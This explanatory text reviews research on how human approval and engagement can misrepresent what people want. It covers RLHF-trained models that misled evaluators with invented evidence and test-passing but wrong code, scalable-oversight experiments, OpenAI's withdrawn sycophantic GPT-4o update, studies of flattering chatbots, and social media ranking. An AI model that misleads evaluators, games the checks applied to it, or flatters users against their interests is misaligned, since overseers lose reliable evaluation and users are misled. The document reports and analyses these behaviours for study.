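Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested real evaluators on two tasks with known answers:

- **Reading:** a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, typically about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answer.
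- **Programming:** a language model wrote a program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators rated their confidence that each output was correct, and a rating above 50% counted as approval. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

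The researchers trained the reading model once with a specialised reward model, fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and once with a general reward model, fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, the model earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests per program.

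| | Reading, specialised reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in correctness do not affect it. After training with the specialised reward model, the evaluators' verdicts were less accurate than random guessing.

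Evaluators' increased approval of wrong answers is enough to explain the overall rise in approval. With the general reward model, about half the reading answers were wrong, so a 23.5-percentage-point increase in approval of wrong answers would by itself raise overall approval by about 12 points, more than the measured 9.4.

The evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become lazier. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow and often passed all of the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%,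 but it failed the first test the evaluator tried.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness and had people evaluate the results on 160 of the questions. More outputs were correct, but approval rose only slightly or fell. A developer who chose between training methods by approval would have preferred the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, training on correctness had not improved the model's explanations, so evaluators were often unsure about its answers. People may reasonably want a good explanation too, so correctness is not all of U, but a more convincing argument for a wrong answer doesn't make up for the mistake.

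### Problems with the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems in the reading experiments. The training program cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of questions were unanswerable from what remained, according to a check by the language model GPT-4o. The model being trained therefore usually could not find the right answer. The reward models received no passage at all, so they could not identify the right answer either, and training could reward little except a persuasive argument.

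They repeated the training with the general reward model, first using roughly the original set-up. The reward rose and correctness fell slightly, as before. They then gave the full passage to both models, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the passages again, the model learned little beyond guessing, though its correctness no longer fell as the reward rose.

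The original researchers responded that they left the information out deliberately because real evaluators also have limited information, but their paper did not mention this. Unlike the reward model, an evaluator with three minutes can check a quotation against the passage, even if she doesn't read all of it.

The criticism greatly weakens the evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people about what they have read. It is weaker for the programming task, where the program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. A limit on answer length may also have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that training. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

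The critics also did not repeat the human evaluations, and their criticism does not undermine the finding that people approved many more of the wrong outputs after training, whatever caused the outputs to change. Approval is therefore an unreliable reference standard when two systems differ in how persuasive they are. The evaluators' short time limits probably made their approval less reliable, but the study did not test how much more accurate they would be with more time.

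### Giving evaluators help

More time is no use to an evaluator who lacks the necessary knowledge, but help from an AI system might be. In 2021, Cotra proposed a way to test such help, called *sandwiching* because the AI system's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the procedure:

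1. Researchers choose a task that a model can do better than non-experts but not as well as experts.
2. Non-experts try to get reliable results from the model, without any help from experts, until they are satisfied.
3. Experts judge the results.
4. The researchers improve the method and try again.

For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting doctors or medical books. Doctors would then check the advice. Their judgement would serve as the reference standard and show how often the non-experts were satisfied with wrong advice.

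Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. Another answered questions from QuALITY, the source of Wen's reading task, with five minutes for each story of about 5,000 words. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

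| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Help from the model closed about 55% of the gap between one person and the experts on MMLU, and about 63% on QuALITY. People also did better with the model than the model did alone, so they were not simply copying its answers. Some asked it for a quotation and then looked for it in the story. Others asked about each possible answer in a new conversation to see whether the model's responses contradicted each other.

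The model's help also made people overconfident. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, overtaking accuracy. The weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. In some cases, participants accepted a false claim from the model because it sounded plausible and they could not check it.

The experiment had only five people in each group. The researchers excluded the best performer from each because that person outperformed the model without help, which broke the assumption that participants needed it. The expert figure for MMLU was an estimate of what a committee of specialists would score. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of using the model worked. People who supervise a system on questions nobody has answered would not have this feedback.

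The model had been trained to be a helpful assistant, so the experiment does not show how people would cope with a model trained to persuade them. *Debate* is a harder test, in which a model argues for and against a proposed answer and a person decides which side is right. On one side, the model must argue as well as it can for a wrong answer, so the method works only if the person can tell that this answer is wrong.

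### The need for someone who knows the answer

Sandwiching requires experts or an answer key. For tasks that no expert can judge, researchers have to assume that a method that worked on easier tasks will still work. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that methods for supervising advanced systems are hard to verify because people struggle to evaluate the tasks that require them. The set of suitable tasks also shrinks as models improve. A current model might match estimated expert accuracy on MMLU without human help, and those questions would then no longer fit the design.

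An expert's knowledge also covers only part of what a person wants. If an assistant persuades Mara to take a damp flat that she believes is dry, a surveyor can show that her approval was a mistake. A lawyer can tell her whether the lease is sound. But neither can tell her whether she would be happier with more daylight or a shorter commute.

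## The GPT-4o update that users rated well and OpenAI withdrew

Many questions people ask chatbots, such as whether to leave a job or who was to blame for a quarrel, have no answer key. For these, developers rely heavily on users' ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, after a trial in which users seemed to like it. Three days later the company began to withdraw it because it was too *sycophantic*, meaning that it agreed with people and flattered them whether or not they were right.

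OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared within days, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with more detail. Neither gives figures for the tests.

### What changed in training

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (the company's document on how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects how the model behaves.

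The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

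Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.6 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the frank reply earns 0.7 − 0.1w and the flattering one earns 0.5 + 0.4w. Training favours the frank reply when w is below 0.4 and the flattering one when w is above 0.4. Two changes that each raise the effective weight from 0.3 to 0.38 would look harmless separately, but together they could raise it above 0.4.

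### What the tests found

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it to everyone.

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| Expert testers | Long conversations with the new model | Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
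| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

In an A/B test, some users get the new version while the rest keep the old one. The update had good test results, but a few experts had a bad feeling about it. OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI said the model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes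 it endorsing harmful statements.

### How each measurement could look good

A model can become more sycophantic, for example by praising a terrible business plan, and still solve the same maths problems as before, so the offline tests could miss the change. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

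The A/B test had a worse defect, because OpenAI now used thumbs ratings in both training and testing. If users reward undeserved praise, training on their ratings produces more of it, and a test that counts the same kind of rating scores the change as an improvement. A gold reward model that shares an error with its proxies fails in the same way. The A/B test also used side-by-side preferences and usage figures, but these come from the same users at the same moment, before they have acted on any advice.

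Averages can also hide a serious problem. Suppose one rated reply in fifty concerns an important personal decision, and the update turns every one of those ratings from a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down. Overall approval falls by only two percentage points, and a three-point rise on everything else more than offsets it. If the replies are flattering, users making important decisions may press thumbs-up too, so even their ratings may not show the problem.

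The expert testers noticed something wrong, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. They also judged the model partly against the Model Spec, which is OpenAI's standard and not necessarily the user's.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its pre-launch checks, improve its A/B tests and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates. Behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even when the A/B results were good. In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when collecting feedback. That would help only if people stop liking flattery as they get more of it.

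### Liking an answer and benefiting from it

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 people in the United States, that measured how much people liked a reply separately from how it affected them. All three were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans in advance.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who was wrong. The readers had blamed the person who posted the story, but GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Each participant read a reply that either took their side or blamed them. According to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the flattering replies came from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so restoring an earlier version did not eliminate sycophancy.

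In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version, in points on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, stated source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
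|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the first and third experiments, participants rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality. Their belief that they were in the right was 62% higher in the first experiment and 25% higher in the third, and their willingness to repair the relationship was 28% and 10% lower. These percentages depend partly on the scale starting at 1. On a scale from 0 to 6, the 62% would have been about 89%, so the differences in points are easier to interpret.

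The score for willingness to repair combined three questions, about apologising, doing something to make things better, and changing something about oneself. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who got the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with only 50% of those who got the flattering reply. An ordinary A/B test would have recorded only the bottom two rows of the table, so the flattering version would have won.

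Asking people whether the chatbot was biased would not have revealed the problem either. Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair", and according to the preprint, they mentioned objectivity about as often as participants who used the critical chatbot. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in the reply without reducing its effect on their judgement.

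These experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. In the live chats, nobody had established who was in the wrong, and the critical chatbot blamed everyone, including any participants who had behaved well. The live experiment therefore shows that a chatbot's verdict changes people's opinion of their own conduct, but not that the flattered participants ended up with a less accurate opinion than the criticised ones.

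The evidence of harm is stronger for the imagined quarrels, because forum readers had at least voted on who was at fault. By that standard, ordinary chatbots also often take the wrong side. Across 11 models and 2,000 posts whose authors the forum had blamed, the models sided with the author 51% of the time on average. Forum readers are not a neutral authority on personal conflicts, but Cheng and colleagues got similar results with other human judges.

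### Three weeks of flattering advice

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added the missing neutral condition in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants. One version of GPT-4o supported the user's views. For the neutral version, a second pass removed any validating language from the model's replies. Two of the studies also included a version that challenged the user.

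In the last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three unlabeled versions, in random order, and chose the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic version won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging version were more likely to call its advice objective.

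The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, on topics the researchers had chosen so that uncritical support could do some damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group showed three differences:

- Their preference for asking close friends and family for advice, instead of the chatbot, was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale.
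- They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by other people. The gap was 0.13 points, against 0.56 in the neutral group.
- They were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 points against 5.70.

These effects are small, and the researchers had registered the measure of social satisfaction as exploratory. They found no significant difference in emotional well-being, in the time people spent with others, in how well people felt other humans understood them, or in *intellectual humility*, the willingness to accept that one might be wrong. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral version. Some of the large effects that Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore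 have come from the critical replies, although the two teams asked different questions.

The three-week study casts doubt on OpenAI's plan to rely on long-term satisfaction. Participants kept rating the sycophantic conversations as more helpful than the neutral ones, and they felt increasingly understood by the chatbot. A developer who waited three weeks and then asked the same questions would still have preferred the sycophantic version. To be useful, a later rating has to include new information, such as how the advice turned out.

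Chatbots that resist agreeing with users also get lower ratings. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared several chatbot personas. On a benchmark of contested opinions, the "objective" persona agreed with users' stated views 54.8% of the time, the ordinary chatbot 71.7% and a heavily sycophantic one 89.5%. The objective persona was more accurate under pressure, but people found it less respectful and less satisfying than the others. In a writing task, the quality of the finished text did not differ significantly between personas, so better work does not explain the differences in satisfaction. Some people may have disliked the objective persona's manner rather than its honesty.

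### How users rate real conversations

Outside experiments, developers can compare ratings with what happens later in the conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that might leave someone less able to run their own life by leading them to false beliefs, value judgements that are not really theirs, or actions that conflict with their values. Another model classified the conversations so that no researcher had to read them.

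Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic. In some, Claude confirmed a user's theory that people were conspiring to follow them. In others, it wrote messages to a partner or an ex that the user sent word for word.

The researchers then looked at more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The share was well below average when there were signs that someone had actually adopted value judgements that were not their own, or had acted against their values. People who had sent messages Claude wrote for them said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". But ratings stayed above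 average when people had apparently adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still held them.

Part of this apparent reversal follows from the method, although one would also expect a reversal if ratings miss what people want on reflection. The signs of a harmful action often included an expression of regret, and people who say they regret a conversation tend to rate it badly. The comparison is also between different conversations rather than one person's earlier and later opinions. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and people who press the rating buttons may differ from those who don't.

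Training on such ratings may reproduce the problem. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit replies that take over a person's judgement. The preference model sometimes scored these replies higher than the alternatives, and optimising replies to score well on it did not reliably make them less common.

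### Users who notice the flattery

Some ChatGPT users dislike its flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. Some users tested for flattery by proposing deliberately bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, or by putting the same question to another company's chatbot. Many wrote standing instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them, learned to skip the compliments, or moved to a competitor. One user had believed in a project because ChatGPT praised it, and gave it up after learning how freely ChatGPT gave praise.

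The researchers estimated that about 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy and about 10% was positive about it. Some people dealing with trauma or isolation said that the validation had helped them, and a few credited it with saving their lives. The researchers got these percentages by counting words in posts they found by searching for terms related to flattery. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about ChatGPT users in general, but they do show that one average rating combines the ratings of people who want opposite things.

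*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people rated a computer higher after it flattered them, even though they recognised the praise as insincere. A thumbs-up can therefore come from someone who would say, if asked, that they don't trust the compliment.

### Whose standard counts

The evidence so far fits two explanations. The first is that ratings capture momentary pleasure and miss what people would want on reflection, much as Harsanyi's patient asks for a medicine that will not cure him. The second is that users have said what they want, and researchers are overruling them by applying their own standards. Cheng and colleagues count an apology as a good outcome, OpenAI relies on its Model Spec, and Anthropic used one model to decide whether another had distorted somebody's values. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their users may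 have a lasting wish to defer.

The objection about imposed standards is persuasive when people want comfort and get it, but much less so when they think they are getting something else. Someone who talks to a chatbot after a bad day, knowing that it will take her side, has made no mistake, and an expert's lower rating would be irrelevant. But the participants who called a flattering chatbot "objective" were wrong about what they had received, and we can say so without deciding who was to blame for their quarrels. If Mara asks a chatbot because she wants to know whether she treated her sister unfairly, an answer that would have been "no" whatever she had done fails by her own standard.

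Asking the same people again would help to show how many are in each position. Researchers could assign people at random to flattering or neutral advice, collect a rating straight away, and collect another a month later, when they know how things turned out. Suppose the flattering advice averages 5.9 at first and 5.2 later, while the neutral advice goes from 5.4 to 5.5. The flattering advice would have gone from a 0.5-point lead to a 0.3-point deficit, which would support the view that the first ratings missed something. If both averages hardly moved, the case for overruling users would be weaker. The neutral group is necessary because people may rate any advice differently once they know the outcome.

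Later ratings can be misleading too, because the advice may have shaped them. If a chatbot convinces someone that her sister is to blame for a quarrel, she may still be grateful a month later, as the users with false beliefs apparently were. A fall in the ratings is therefore more informative than a steady rating. Researchers could reduce the problem by giving people new information before the second rating, such as the sister's account of the quarrel or the instructions the chatbot had been following. Cheng and colleagues told their live-chat participants at the end how the chatbot had been set up, but the quality ratings they report came before that explanation. Asking participants to rate the advice again afterwards would have shown whether they still thought it was good.

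It would also help to ask people beforehand whether they want support or an honest assessment, and score the reply against their answer. Researchers could test the same thing with less work by repeating the choice between three chatbots, this time with accurate labels. If most people still picked the one labelled as always taking their side, it would be hard to argue that they had been misled. If they switched, their unlabelled choice would have been a poor guide to what they wanted.

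## Social media feeds: what people click and what they say they want

A social media platform records what its users do in the app, so it doesn't have to rely on them to rate posts. In early 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted whether a user would engage with a post in any of ten ways, such as replying to it, sharing it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Ranking posts this way assumes that people want to see what they engage with. But someone may linger on a post because it infuriates her, and later wish she had never seen it.

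### Asking users about their own feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the posts Twitter's algorithm chose with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users in the United States installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts the algorithm had picked for them. The extension covered the page while it worked, so nobody saw the posts early. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from the accounts each person followed, which is what a chronological feed would have shown.

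Each person then rated both sets of posts, shuffled together. They judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. For political posts, they also rated how partisan the post was, whether it was hostile to the author's opponents, and how it made them feel about each political side. Because the same people rated both sets, differences in taste between people cannot explain the results. The chronological posts came from accounts they had chosen to follow, so the comparison shows what the algorithm added to those choices.

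The table gives the difference between the two sets in standard deviations. A positive number means that the algorithm's posts scored higher.

| What users reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
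| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.06 would put the algorithm's average post above about 52% of the chronological posts, and a difference of 0.47 would put it above about 68%. The algorithm therefore greatly increased anger on the page but hardly increased the number of posts that people wanted. On politics, it chose posts that people wanted less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than with the chronological feed, so an evaluator who looked only at time spent would have recorded an improvement.

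The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty posts one by one is not much like scrolling. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them. The algorithm therefore already influences some of what appears in the chronological feed, and the comparison may understate the algorithm's full effect.

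### Ranking posts by stated preference

Milli and colleagues used the same answers to build a third feed. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty posts 1 if the person wanted to see posts like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person did not want to see them. The ten highest-scoring posts made up the new feed, with ties broken at random. These posts were less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's, and they left readers happier.

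We can't use the same ratings to show that people would prefer this feed, because the researchers chose its posts for their high ratings. OpenAI's test of GPT-4o had a similar problem, because OpenAI used thumbs ratings for both training and testing. The changes in anger and hostility are more informative, because the researchers did not select posts on that basis.

As a side effect, the new feed included fewer posts from the reader's political opponents, which accounted for almost all of the drop in partisanship. Hostility fell because fewer posts attacked the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Suppose two posts in Mara's feed attack the party she votes for and two attack its rivals. If she rejects only the first two, the feed has half as many hostile posts, but all the remaining ones attack the rivals.

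Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the score is for. Mara got more of what she asked for, so a measure of her preferences should not penalise it. The harm falls partly on other people in her country. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts that were less hostile to the reader's opponents, hostility fell greatly and readers did not see more posts from their own side. The pool was also very small, with only twenty posts, and the algorithm had picked half of them for engagement. A platform could search millions of posts for civil ones from the other side.

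Other researchers have asked people to describe the feed they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed built from an interview with them to the baseline feed, 23% had no preference, and 29% preferred the baseline even after a careful interview. Among people who specified their feed through a structured manual process, preferences were almost evenly split. This is a better test than reusing the ratings, because people judged the finished feed after saying what they wanted.

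*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) ranks posts by how well they match a person's basic values, as measured by a questionnaire. In its first experiment, 141 people compared pairs of feeds and tried to identify which one had been ranked using a particular value. This tests whether the ranking expresses the value, but someone can recognise a value in a feed without wanting to read that feed.

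### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Even a platform that aims only to make its users happy could make them worse off by maximising engagement. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how, using a model in which each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user continues to the next post without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account that the impulsive self may keep the user there too long.

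The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- W is the value of what she could otherwise do in the time one post takes.
- q is the probability, after each post, that she is still interested.
- p is the probability that a post appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the impulsive self keeps her scrolling for another p/(1 − p) posts on average. These are worth nothing to the reflective self, and each costs her W. Therefore

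average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p).

She doesn't open the app if her average utility would be negative. Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, so she wants to read ten posts on average. Suppose also that the platform gradually makes its posts more moreish.

| p | Unwanted posts | Session length | Reflective self's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
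| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 19 if she opened the app | 0 | 0 |

From the first row to the fourth, her time on the platform nearly doubles while her utility falls by 90%. At p = 0.95, a visit would give her negative utility, so she stops visiting. Her measured engagement climbs steadily and then drops to zero, which resembles the way some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

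Better posts can produce the same session length. If p stays at 0 and q rises to about 0.947, she also reads 19 posts on average, but her utility is 19 instead of 1. The platform cannot tell from session length alone which of these changes it has made.

Moreishness isn't always bad, since posts that appeal to the impulsive self may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v = 2 + p. Her utility then rises from 10 to a peak of about 14.7 at p = 0.68, when the average session is about 12 posts. Engagement keeps growing until p = 0.95, when she reads about 30 posts and her utility is zero. This is another example of overoptimisation, with session length as the proxy.

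The reflective self decides whether to open the app, so that decision is more informative about a person's true preferences than the length of a visit. Milli and colleagues mention a recommender system that applies this idea by judging recommendations partly by when people return. But in the model, a return visit shows only that the person expects a utility above zero, and habit could also bring people back.

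Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual preferences. Most people who have eaten more than they meant to will find this reasonable, but it is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and data on scrolling cannot confirm it.

### Paying people to scroll less

Economists have looked for choices that people make more reflectively. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) studied people who were paid to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Participants spent more time with friends and family, and also more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarised, and their subjective well-being rose. After the experiment, they used Facebook less and valued it less.

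The fall in value matters because economists often measure what a free service is worth by how much someone would have to be paid to give it up. If Mara asks for $100 before a month without Facebook and $85 afterwards, the first figure may have overstated what Facebook was worth to her, and she may have discovered that she didn't miss it much. Or the month away may have weakened a habit and changed her preferences, in which case both figures could have been right when she gave them.

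Deactivation also removes the use people value along with the use they regret. To separate the two, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. They randomly assigned two treatments:

- **Bonus:** for three weeks, participants earned $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the following three weeks, with no payment, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.
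- **Limit:** participants could set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to do so, but 78% set limits that actually restricted their use and kept them to the end. Use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks.

The lasting effect of the bonus suggests that using the apps is habit-forming. People's use of the limits suggests a self-control problem, because someone who always did what she intended would have no reason to block her own phone. Participants would have given up $4.20 on average to keep the limits for three weeks. People in the control group also underestimated their future use by about 4%, even though the survey had just reminded them of their recent use.

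### From minutes to dollars

The two treatments together put a price on temptation. The bonus shows how strongly people respond to money: $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day. In the first three weeks, the limits reduced it by 24.3 minutes. If people respond in proportion to the price, the payment that would have had the same effect as the limits is

$2.50 × 24.3/56 = about $1.09 an hour.

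On this account, people at the moment of use act as if an hour on these apps were worth $1.09 more than they would say in advance. The loss rises from almost nothing on the first unwanted minute of the day to a rate of $1.09 an hour on the last, so it averages half that rate. Over 24.3 unwanted minutes a day, the loss comes to about 22 cents, or $4.62 in three weeks, which is close to the $4.20 that participants were willing to give up to keep their limits.

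Habit makes the problem larger in the long run. Allcott and colleagues estimate that an extra minute a day on the apps over one three-week period adds about a third of a minute a day in the next. As those effects accumulate, the 24 minutes grow to 48. By this estimate, people would rather avoid 31% of the 153 minutes that participants spent on the apps each day.

Several assumptions turn these choices into a measure of welfare:

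- What a person chooses in advance is what she really wants, and any extra use in the moment is a mistake.
- The limits remove all of the temptation and nothing else. If they remove only part of it, the true figure is higher.
- Use responds to price along a straight line, and habits fade at a constant rate.
- One person's use does not affect anyone else's. If Mara posts more because her friends do, everyone's lack of self-control makes everyone else's worse.
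- Past use has no direct effect on present well-being. The experiment could not measure such an effect, so Allcott and colleagues say that they cannot do a full welfare analysis.

The conclusion depends mostly on the first assumption. It is plausible when someone sets a limit of half an hour and regrets breaking it. But Mara may set the limit on Monday without knowing that her sister will need to talk on Tuesday, and then her later choice is better informed than her earlier one. The model may also treat habit incorrectly, since it predicts that the effect of the limits should grow as habits weaken, but in the experiment the effect shrank slightly.

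The participants had volunteered, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, so an unexplained button in an app would probably have less effect. Reweighting the sample to resemble the US population increased the estimated effect of self-control problems. The effect also varies widely between people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary of the evidence, reports that these problems account for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

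The same summary estimates the total loss at about $20.3 billion a year for 254 million American users. It also cites estimates that a single platform provides Americans with $50 billion to over $300 billion of value a year. People can therefore use social media more than they would like and still be better off with it than without it. The bonus had a small effect on reported well-being. It raised an overall index by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better, but did not significantly change happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

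### When the feed changes what people want

Evidence from X (formerly Twitter) suggests that a feed can change at least some of the reflective self's preferences, which this section has so far treated as fixed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed engaged more and became more conservative in some opinions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to think the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable.

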